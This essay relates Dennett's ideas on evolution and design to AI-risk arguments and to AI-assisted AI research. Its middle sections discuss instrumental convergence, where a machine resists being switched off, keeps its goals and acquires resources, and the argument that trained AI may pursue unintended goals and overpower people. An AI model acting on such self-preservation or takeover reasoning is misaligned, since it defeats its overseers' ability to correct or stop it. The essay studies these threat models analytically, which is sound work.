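The size of the space of possible minds is a good reason not to say that no AI could ever be hostile, or that every AI must be, but it isn't a reason to expect any particular AI to be strange. Nobody will build a mind by picking a trillion bits at random, which would nearly always produce gibberish. Engineers start with methods they already have, train their systems largely on what people have written, and keep the ones that customers like. Dennett counts a design as possible only relative to a starting place and a way of moving through the space. On his view, we should ask how hard a mind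 would be to reach from where we are, and the size of the space doesn't settle that. A system trained on human writing might end up close to human minds, or only seem to.

Dennett and the risk writers therefore use the space for nearly opposite purposes. Dennett was arguing against people who saw a gulf between human minds and everything else, so he stressed that a continuous path leads from bacteria to Bach. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing against people who assumed that any intelligent machine would think like a person, so they stressed how far a machine's mind could be from a human one. The two claims are compatible, because a continuous path can still end far from where it started.

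### If blind evolution could do it

Dennett believed that intelligent programs must exist somewhere in the library of all programs because evolution has already produced brains. Other writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec early on, went further and argued that people would soon find one. They usually reason that evolution is blind and wasteful and human engineers are neither, so engineers should be able to produce intelligence much faster.

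Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined this argument in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). In one version, engineers wouldn't even need to understand minds, because they could simulate evolution on a computer until intelligence appeared. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that the world's animals, most of them insects and other small creatures, have about 10^25 neurons between them. A very simple model of a neuron takes around 1,000 operations a second. Running a billion years of this in a single year would therefore require

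10^25 × 1,000 × 10^9 = 10^37

operations a second, and more realistic neurons would require far more. Bostrom thought that this would remain out of reach even if computers kept improving at their historical rate for a century. Engineers could avoid much of the waste, for instance by rewarding intelligence directly instead of waiting for it to help some animal survive, but nobody knows how much that would save.

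Shulman and Bostrom's main concern was that the evolution of intelligence on Earth might be almost no evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce it. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10^20. If the universe is big enough, it will still evolve somewhere, and whoever evolves there will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. They would find the same if it happened on one planet in a thousand. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is biased because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

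How serious the problem is depends on a dispute in probability theory. Under the "self-sampling assumption", you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Both theories about planets then predict what we see, so our existence doesn't favour either. Under the "self-indication assumption", you should also give more weight to theories on which more observers exist. The theory with one planet in a thousand has 10^17 times as many inhabited planets as the other, so its probability relative to the other rises by that factor. This would rescue the evolutionary argument completely. But the same assumption would let someone with no astronomical evidence be almost certain that the universe is as crowded as possible, which many people find hard to accept.

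Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that the selection effect couldn't have produced. The best is convergent evolution, which Dennett had used in his discussion of eyes. Crows, elephants and octopuses can all solve difficult problems, and each lineage evolved this ability separately from ours. We would exist even if these animals had never evolved such abilities, so the abilities are evidence that some of the steps towards intelligence are fairly easy. But this evidence covers only part of the route. Humans and octopuses share an ancestor that may already have had simple nerves, so the difficult part might have come before it. The octopus evidence also doesn't show that later steps, such as learning arithmetic, are easy, because no octopus has taken them.

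They also used a model by the physicist Brandon Carter. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available period, even if some are much harder than others. If a planet is habitable for L years, the average gap is

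L ÷ (n + 1)

With five very unlikely steps in five billion years, the expected gap between steps is about 830 million years, so it would be surprising if several had occurred in the roughly 600 million years since the first nervous systems. The model can't rule out one such step in that time, and it can't be used to estimate how hard it was for nerves to evolve in the first place.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a weaker, probabilistic version of the argument survives, which seems right. The selection effect never threatened Dennett's own version, because the effect concerns how easily evolution finds intelligence, not whether there is any to find. The AI proofs of 2026 are more direct evidence of what engineers can build, and producing them didn't require simulating a billion years of evolution.

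### Forced moves and useful subgoals

Yudkowsky warned against generalising about all possible minds, but he and Bostrom both make one very broad generalisation, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Bostrom argues for this in *The Superintelligent Will* and calls it the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to another goal. A brilliant machine could, without contradiction, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

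Machines with different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same subgoals. Whether a machine's goal is to count sand, calculate digits of pi or cure malaria, it can't pursue that goal if somebody has switched it off, and it will achieve more if it is cleverer and has more equipment. Bostrom calls this tendency instrumental convergence. The subgoals he lists are staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. *The Selfish Machine* points out that the argument doesn't depend on machines having evolved by natural selection.

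A small example shows why it might hold. Suppose a machine can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is picked at random, so that it is equally likely to prefer any of the four outcomes, it will have a reason to stay on three times out of four. If staying on kept 99 outcomes available, the figure would be 99%. In 2021 Alexander Turner and his colleagues proved more general results for idealised agents that always make the best choice.

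This has the same structure as Dennett's account of forced moves, which are also necessary only for those with something to lose. His sleeper robot is an even closer parallel, because its one assigned goal gives it reasons to find energy, avoid danger and make alliances.

But the two kinds of convergence have different causes. Dennett expects life on other planets to have a metabolism because anything without one would have died out, whether or not any organism knew this, whereas Bostrom expects a machine to protect itself because it will work out that it has to. His argument therefore applies only to machines that plan, and best to those that plan far ahead. A program that answers one question and then stops might be extremely clever and still have no use for any of his subgoals.

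Convergence can also cause conflict when agents converge on something scarce. Everyone in the universe can use arithmetic, Dennett's favourite example, without leaving less for anyone else, but an agent that uses energy or raw materials leaves less for others. Two agents with unrelated final goals may both need the same power station, and this is why Bostrom argues that a machine that cares only about sand would be dangerous to people.

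Dennett gave no reason to think that final goals would converge, since he always described forced moves as relative to a creature's goals and circumstances. So Bostrom's position extends Dennett's more than it rejects it. The weak point in Bostrom's argument is the step from what is possible to what is likely. The 99% in the example depends on choosing the goal at random, and developers are at least trying to choose a good one. Bostrom accepts that we may also be able to predict a machine's goals from its designers' intentions, if they are competent enough, or from its origins, if someone makes it by copying a human brain. The argument is alarming only if there is some reason to think that developers won't get the goals they are aiming for.

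### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gave such a reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they took it from evolution. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow an AI rather than crafting it. They use gradient descent to adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, and they understand this procedure much better than they understand what it produces.
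2. Natural selection shaped our ancestors in a comparable way, by the single standard of how many copies of their genes survived.
3. It did not produce creatures that wanted copies of their genes. It produced creatures that wanted sweet food, sex and company, which usually led to more copies in the conditions of the time.
4. When people became clever enough to change those conditions, they found ways to get what they wanted without what selection had rewarded. They now make sweeteners with no calories and have sex with contraception.
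5. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful may come to want something that merely went along with high scores during training, and its developers won't be able to tell in advance what that is.
6. Once such an AI is much more capable than people, it will pursue that instead, and people will be in the way.

An early version of this idea appears in *An Alien God* (2007), where Yudkowsky contrasted evolution with an engineer. He wrote that an engineer would have made our taste buds track what we need, so that lettuce would taste delicious to someone short of vitamins. Evolution gave us a fixed liking for calories because calories had always been scarce. In 2002 he had expected AI to come from people who planned it with foresight. By 2025 he thought the main method of making AI was much more like evolution than like engineering, and he used the old contrast to argue that the builders of AI don't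 know what they are building.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI as "grown, not crafted," which is nearly a paraphrase of the idea the Victorian critic found so absurd in Darwin, that one could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this idea was the best news in biology, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as the problem with AI.

The third and fourth steps are hard to deny when applied to people. But humans are only one case, and a mixed one, because many still want children and go to great trouble to have them. The human case is better evidence that the results of such a process are hard to predict than that they would almost certainly be fatal. Developers can also inspect a system during training and change what they reward, as dog breeders do, whereas nobody supervised natural selection. How much that helps depends on how similar training and selection are,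 which researchers have begun to test.

Dennett had told a very similar story in 1995, about the sleeper's robot, but he didn't find it frightening. He needed the robot to stray from its owner's wishes to show that a machine could really mean something, and his argument didn't depend on whether the sleeper ever woke up.

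## Whether planned invention and machine training differ in kind from natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution works only if the two operate in similar ways. Dennett's idea of a single Design Space likewise depends on evolution resembling human invention, and the obvious difference between those two is that inventors plan.

Dennett thought planning was a kind of selection. In his 2001 address on authorship, he proposed that every work of human genius comes from a cascade of mechanical processes that generate and test candidates. Inventors, like his Popperian creatures, can test ideas in their heads and discard the bad ones. León (2026), in *Cuando el “ácido universal” darwiniano entra en contacto con la creatividad humana*, builds a theory of creativity on this proposal, which Dennett never worked out in detail. León points out that many people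 who have given up Paley's argument about organisms still accept a version of it about culture, in which every clever invention must have come from a mind that intended it. León thinks much of the work of invention accumulates over generations, and that the people doing it needn't understand it.

Yudkowsky thinks planning can make changes that selection can't, such as turning the human retina the right way round. He could be right even if invention is itself selection among ideas, because an idea can pass through unworkable stages that would kill an animal. It is harder to explain where the ideas come from. If inventors' ideas were as random as mutations, testing alone would explain their success. But if inventors mostly think of things that are likely to work, their understanding explains much of it, and a Darwinian has to explain how they acquired that understanding.

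### Inventors as a source of variation

Historians and anthropologists have proposed several evolutionary theories of technology. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, compares three of them with six principles of biological evolution. The three core principles, which Darwin started from, are variation, inheritance and differences in success. The other three are that inheritance works through genes, new variants come from mutation and recombination, and the whole process is blind.

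George Basalla's theory keeps only the core principles of evolution. He treats hammers and steam engines as members of species, and thinks people choose among them much as breeders choose among dogs. Joel Mokyr applies evolution to techniques instead, because a new technique, such as a new way of washing one's hands, may not involve a new object. He compares a society's knowledge of the world to genes and its techniques to the bodies that genes build. For example, the old theory that illness came from an imbalance of fluids led to the technique of bleeding patients. In both theories, people consciously produce the variants and consciously choose among them.

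Robert Aunger is the only one of the three who treats invention as a blind process. He relies on memes, Richard Dawkins's term for units of culture that spread by copying, as genes do. In Aunger's theory, even a designer's thoughts result from memes varying and competing in the designer's brain. His theory is the closest of the three to Dennett's position, but as Brey presents it, it is more a view about how minds must work than an empirical finding.

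Brey doubts that blindness is a good test even in biology, because animals choose their mates and predators choose their prey. Unlike an engineer working on engines, though, a fox isn't trying to improve rabbits. Brey accepts that designers use far more foresight in producing variants than nature does. But designers have much less control over which products people buy, so that stage looks more like natural selection than the production of variants does. Brey concludes that more than one explanation can be valid. For example, a pan has a curved handle because its designer wanted it to be easy to grip, but no one person's intentions explain how kitchens changed over a century.

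The computer scientist Edward Lee thinks Dennett gave software designers too much credit. In his 2017 book, Dennett used a lift controller as an example of top-down design, because an engineer has to specify each of its responses. Lee objects that Wikipedia, banking systems and smartphones consist of components that survived decades of revision while many alternatives failed. Several web browsers competed in the 1990s, for instance, and most died out after Microsoft began to include its own with Windows for free. Lee thinks a programmer is partly a designer and partly a breeder who recombines existing programs.

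Lee is more Darwinian about software than Dennett was. Competition among browsers doesn't explain how anyone wrote a working browser, though Lee is right that nobody planned the internet as a whole. Unlike a mutation, a new program can differ from its predecessors in thousands of coordinated ways.

### The wheel experiments

Psychologists have tried to measure how much understanding invention requires. Maxime Derex and his colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes held a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12^4 = 20,736 arrangements. A wheel spins up more easily if the weights are close to the hub. It can also start faster if it is unbalanced, with its heavier side beginning near the top.

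Seventy students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and all but the first in each chain began by seeing the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The first students' final wheels averaged about 124 metres an hour and the fifth students' about 146. The maximum was about 154. To test their understanding, each student then judged which wheel was faster in each of ten pairs. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth students 4.5, so understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

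Another 70 students could also pass on a written theory, but this made little difference to their wheels. Only six of the 56 inherited theories mentioned both the position of the weights relative to the hub and the balance of the wheel. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors learned more about it and less about the other, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

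Derex and his colleagues concluded that people can arrive at complicated technology, such as a well-made bow, by keeping small improvements they don't understand. This would be a human case of competence without comprehension. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a critic named Morin objected that "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques", and pointed out that the students had avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects. Derex's team agreed that intelligence plays some part.

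François Osiurak and his colleagues suspected that the test of understanding was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak recalls noticing that students could answer "no difference" for each pair of wheels, but that this answer was always wrong. Someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would get about 3.3 out of 10, while someone who guessed between the other two would get about 5. Students who expected "no difference" to be right about a third of the time would lose marks even if they understood the wheel fairly well.

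Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) built their own wheel, wrote two new 24-question tests without the misleading option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, they reported that understanding did increase as the wheels got faster. They concluded that people need technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, to learn from one another's inventions. Derex et al. had argued in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, a response to an earlier article by Osiurak and a colleague, that this kind of view leaves out how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills without learning from others.

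A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains and reported it in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). They also removed the "no difference" option, and they graded each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test of paired wheels were unrelated to either theory grades or wheel speed. The team concluded that the original experiment was flawed because it gave people practice in building wheels and then tested whether they could compare them.

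So the evidence that the students learned nothing is weak. But the later experiments don't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because seeing faster wheels could also have helped people write better theories. The task is also easier to do without understanding than most real invention is, because there are only four weights to move, every attempt gets an accurate score within seconds, and a bad wheel does no harm.

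A newer experiment shows that what people think they understand can stop improvement altogether. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, Saral, Singh and colleagues, including Derex (2026), asked 480 people to feed nine plants in a virtual field. Blue nutrients cost 2 units each, yellow 6 and red 10. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient, for a total of 18. People worked in 40 chains of four generations, with three people per generation, and could see the previous generation's scores and advice.

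When all the plants were grey, the scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, the scores didn't improve significantly. Many people matched the colours, giving red nutrients to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. This cost about five times as much as the best solution. People with coloured plants still chose the highest-scoring person to learn from 78% of the time, compared with 72% when the plants were grey. But they tried far fewer different solutions, so selection had less variation to act on.

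Invention differs from natural selection in that people favour ideas that look sensible, while mutations have no such bias. This bias saves people a lot of work when it is right, but when it is wrong it can make them miss a solution that random tinkering would have found.

### How often nature and engineers agree

In *Biomimetics: its practice and theory* (2006), Julian Vincent and his colleagues found that the principles behind biological and technological solutions were 12% similar. That is less overlap than one might expect if evolution and engineering search the same space.

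Vincent's team used TRIZ, a Russian method for solving engineering problems. It begins with a conflict between two requirements, such as making something stronger without making it heavier. As *The Advanced BioTRIZ Method Based on LTE and MPV* explains, TRIZ lists 39 such requirements along both sides of a table, which engineers use to look up principles that have resolved similar conflicts. The team extended the method to biology with 500 biological phenomena and 270 functions. They also sorted solutions by whether each relied mainly on substance, structure, energy, information, space or time, at sizes from atoms to ecosystems.

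The largest contrast was in the use of energy. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* reports that technology used energy to solve problems about 60% of the time, and biology about 5%. An engineer who needs a tougher material may heat or process a new one, whereas an organism usually arranges a few ordinary materials in a more intricate structure.

The 12% figure counts against a strong form of Dennett's view, in which most good solutions are forced moves that any search would find, but not against the idea of a single Design Space. Dennett thought that what a search can reach depends on where it starts and how it moves, and organisms and factories have very different starting points. An animal, unlike a steel mill, has to grow its parts at moderate temperatures while staying alive. The two searches can therefore take entirely different routes through the same space.

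The 12% figure also depends on how people classify solutions. TRIZ was developed for engineering, and a coarser set of principles would have produced more matches. Comparing two branches of engineering by the same measure would help readers interpret the figure.

Designs can pass from organisms to engineering. Vincent (2023), in *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs*, says that engineers can adapt the tube a wood wasp uses to lay its eggs, with little change, into an instrument for looking inside the skull. Vincent argues that every field has trade-offs, so biologists and engineers face problems of the same form even when they solve them differently. This supports Dennett's claim that natural selection and engineers both do design work. It also suggests that engineers can learn a lot from organisms because the two rarely solve problems the same way.

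### What gradient descent changes

Neural networks don't fit neatly on either side of this comparison. Engineers plan how to train them but don't plan most of what results. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly its parts affect one another. Training usually starts with random weights. The network tries some examples, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the error E. The computer then works out how E would change if each weight, w, were slightly larger, and changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

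new w = old w − η × (∂E/∂w)

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The computer repeats this many times with new examples.

| | Natural selection | Planned invention | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, through mutation and recombination | Ideas and prototypes, usually ones that somebody expects to work | All the weights, in a calculated direction |
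| What counts as success | Leaving more descendants | Passing tests, selling, or satisfying the maker | A lower error or a higher reward |
| Who chooses the target | Nobody | Designers and buyers | Developers |
| What passes to the next step | Genes and, in some species, learned habits | Designs, knowledge and tools | The adjusted weights, including everything learned so far |

Calculating the direction of each change makes training far more efficient. If all n weights in a network are changed at random, most of the change is in directions that hardly affect the error. A small random step typically changes the error by only about 1/√n as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error worse. With a billion weights, 1/√n is about 1/32,000.

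But the two methods are related. If you averaged many small random changes, weighting each by how much it helped, the result would point in roughly the same direction as the gradient. Gradient descent calculates this direction faster than a population of slightly different networks could find it by trial and error.

Gradient descent also shares natural selection's main limitation. It can't plan a route through a bad region to a better one, because the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings. In Hinton and Nowlan's problem, where 19 correct connections are no better than none, it would have no slope to follow. If planned design is different because it can cross such gaps, gradient descent is closer to natural selection than to engineering.

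Engineers still choose the data and the target, though, and they can stop, inspect and restart the process. They can also test ideas on a small scale first. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Once several companies have released their models, customers choose among them and rivals copy what works, much as in Brey's account of other technologies.

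### Pope's case against the analogy

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks we can learn almost nothing from evolution about how AI will develop. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023), he responds to an argument from human history. Humans became vastly more capable in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and some AI risk writers expect a similar jump during AI training. They call this jump the sharp left turn, and they worry that methods for keeping AI under control would fail when it happened.

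Pope attributes the human jump to a flaw in how evolution works. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. A brain that makes two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Human culture made it possible to keep some of that learning. Even if people passed on only one part in 10,000 of it, culture would advance around 100,000 times faster than genes. In Pope's view, brains had been improving gradually, and progress exploded because culture preserved some of what people learned.

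The calculation is very rough because it treats one adjustment in a brain as about equal to one generation of selection. But even if the numbers were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be much faster.

Pope argues that nothing similar will happen in AI training, because gradient descent adjusts the weights directly and keeps the result. Developers don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the network and then make one small change to its starting design. Researchers have tried milder versions of this two-level arrangement. One method used between 10 and 40 times as much computing on the inner level as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none on the inner level. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by "insane space clowns" who use landmines as hubcaps. Their cars explode, but other carmakers can't learn anything about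 their own cars from that.

The essay won first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered it in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thought that explaining one event was not enough to rule out evolution as evidence of anything about AI. He argued that requiring exactly the same mechanism would rule out nearly all historical comparisons. Pope replied that the space clowns example shows that two situations can look alike but have completely different causes, in which case we can learn nothing about one from the other.

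Pope has the stronger argument about speed. If culture explains the human jump, the jump is not separate evidence that learning systems tend to take off suddenly. But his explanation may be too simple. Many animals also pass things on without genes, by teaching their young, giving them useful microbes or leaving them dams. If this were an easy way to gain, it would be odd that only one species gained so much. Perhaps human brains had to change in some important way first.

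His argument also depends on how people train AI, which can change. In a comment under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader pointed out that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month would learn more mathematics without being given any new data. The game-playing program AlphaZero had similarly improved by playing against itself, and surpassed all humans within days. The reader thought that language models could not yet do this, and that a sudden advance might follow when they could. Another reader replied that a system can teach itself whenever it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them, by generating many answers and training on the best. Developers have since made this a major part of training, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

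That is Dennett's generate-and-test method again, with gradient descent saving the results. It makes AI training more like an animal learning to repeat whatever brings a reward, but it doesn't recreate evolution's bottleneck, because the network keeps what it learns. Pope accepted that progress might become very fast if AI began doing AI research or seeking out its own training data. He expected such a speedup to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture and easier to study as it happened.

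In a later comment, Pope also argued that a method that can use a system's internal workings controls it better than one that can't, even if nobody understands those workings. Gradient descent uses them by calculating the effect of every weight, while natural selection depends only on whether an animal leaves descendants. This is a good reason to expect training to fit its target more closely than evolution fits creatures to theirs. But developers may still not know what they have made, because the calculation shows which way to move each weight, not what the weights will do together in a new situation.

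AI training therefore doesn't share evolution's slowness, waste of learning or lack of supervision. Like evolution, though, it builds each step on whatever came before and can produce abilities nobody designed or understands. It also responds only to differences that affect the score, which raises Fodor's problem about the frog and the flies again. Two networks that behave identically on every training example get the same score, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. As with the frog, facts about the mechanism may make one network more likely to arise, but the developers' intentions can't unless something in the training reflects them.

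## Whether tools that build better tools speed up without limit

Builders sometimes use a small crane to put up a bigger one. Dennett notes on page 75 that they seldom do this more than once, but that in principle they could put up any number of cranes, each with the help of the one before. He needed such a series to explain how a process as crude as natural selection could have got so far.

An endless series of cranes, each helping to build the next, can still progress slowly. If the first crane takes a year to build and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of them can be built within two years. If each takes twice as long as the last, the first ten will take 1,023 years. Dennett's remark is true in both cases. The rate matters more for AI than it did for his argument, because developers now use AI to build its successors.

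### Yudkowsky and Hanson on self-improvement

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts and their in-person debate from 2011.

Yudkowsky's case begins with the history of search. Brains let animals look for solutions within a lifetime, culture let people keep what others had found, and science gave them better ways to decide which ideas to keep. Each changed how later searching worked, but people still searched with brains whose basic design they couldn't alter. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be changing the searcher itself, and each improved version would be better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky thought such a loop would probably either stall or accelerate sharply. Steady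 growth would require the gains to shrink at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

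Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, and used its own tools in its work. If a head start on self-improving tools were enough to take over the world, this team should have had a good chance. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as big ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea.

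Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into the work of inventing. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain. This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's team didn't take off, but it doesn't show that an AI would. Hanson answered that he couldn't see why AIs would build on their own successes any more than human teams do.

In Hanson's opening posts and the comments printed with them, he and Yudkowsky both describe something like cranes that build cranes, though neither uses the word "crane". Hanson writes about tools that "aid" other tools. Yudkowsky's nearest term is "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. Nothing in these posts suggests that either man got his idea from Dennett.

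The debate was about both how fast growth could become and who would benefit. Hanson agreed that it could become extremely fast. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he estimated that the economy had doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years since the rise of industry. He thought machines able to do human work might cut the doubling time to months or even weeks. But he expected the growth to be widely shared, because information leaks. He thought competitors had ended up closer together after the invention of farming and industry than after earlier breakthroughs, mainly because it had become easier to copy what worked.

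### Three kinds of growth

A simple equation makes the question about speed more precise. Let A be the capability of the tools, and suppose that it grows at a rate of

dA/dt = cA^k

where c is a constant and k measures how strongly better tools help to make further improvements. If k is 1, twice the capability brings twice as much improvement per year. If k is less than 1 the benefit is smaller than that, and if k is more than 1 it is larger.

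Suppose that A starts at 1 and that c is 0.1, so that capability initially grows by 10% a year:

| k | Capability after t years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When k is 0.5, capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is 1, growth is exponential. When k is 2, the formula reaches infinity after ten years. Real capability can't become infinite, so a shortage of something, such as energy or materials, would have to slow growth before then.

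The kind of growth under way can be very hard to identify from early data. If k were 1.1, growth would eventually become explosive, but the first doubling would take 6.7 years and the second 6.2, which is close to the constant doubling time of exponential growth. Capability would have to rise about a thousandfold before its growth rate doubled.

The value of k also depends on how one measures capability. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so the same history gives k = 1 when measured by A and k = 0 when measured by log A. Dennett had no agreed measure of design, and AI researchers have a similar problem.

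### Chips that help to design chips

Computer chips are tools that help make better tools, because engineers design new chips on computers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research had become less productive in farming and medicine.

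Chip density doubled about every two years in this period, so there were roughly 21 doublings. With an 18-fold increase in researchers over that time, each doubling took about 15% more researchers than the one before. These researchers were also using increasingly powerful computers, so the 15% already accounts for the help chips gave in designing chips. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 15% longer than the last, which corresponds to a k of about 0.8. Chips are therefore cranes that helped to build cranes, but progress stayed steady rather than accelerating, and it stayed steady because companies kept hiring researchers.

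This supports Hanson's doubts about UberTool, but it doesn't settle the debate about AI. If AI can do the research, better AI also supplies more researchers, and progress speeds up if their contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. In a field like chips, growth would speed up if each doubling of capability added more than 15% to the total research effort.

### Programs that improve programs

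AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies something like natural selection to computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to "mutate" some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user typically provides, scores the results. The language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so its mutations, unlike those in genes, are not blind.

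Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in training neural networks (*Towards Scientific Intelligence*, 2025). Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one important part of the training software for its Gemini models 23% faster. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this is a clear case of a crane helping to build a crane. But the speedup cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. At 1% a round, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time, and there is no reason to expect later savings to be as easy to find as the first.

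Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested self-modification more directly in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the team used tests instead.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system chooses an agent from its archive. That agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance, because a mediocre one might lead to something better.

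After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes included better editing tools and ways to review their own work.

The most important result for Dennett's idea is that the self-modifying system did better than a version in which the original agent, rather than the improved agents, made all the changes. Improving the agents therefore seems to have made them better at producing further improvements, as one would expect of a crane that builds cranes.

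But the agents were improving only the tools around the language model. The model itself and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same. The scores before and after also can't show acceleration, which would mean later improvements came faster than earlier ones. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two systems go further. Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

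### Choosing the right experiment

Writing code is only part of AI research. If it takes half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work can't go faster, writing code instantly would only double the researcher's output. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, which matters a lot because computing time is expensive.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI makes these decisions, using eight open-ended research tasks and 24 experts, at least two per task. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A model that matched the best expert's score with half as much computing counted as twice as good.

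The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as good as the experts and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. There were only eight tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower end is above the human level. This is strong evidence that AI can be a crane for AI research, since a laboratory that chooses its experiments better gets more out of the same chips.

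The evidence of acceleration is less clear. By this measure, the best models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before. But when Jaffe and Sherburn looked at the models' final scores instead, they found a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. The two measures can differ, even for the same models and tasks, because a slightly better score may take much more computing to reach, so a small gain in score can count as a large gain in efficiency. Efficiency is probably the better measure for forecasting how fast AI research will go, because laboratories are short of computing.

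*TasteVal* gives the model a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose worthwhile problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. A model with unusual but correct opinions would also score badly, but with a score so close to chance, it seems more likely that the model was worse than the researchers at judging proposals.

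### AI's contribution to building AI

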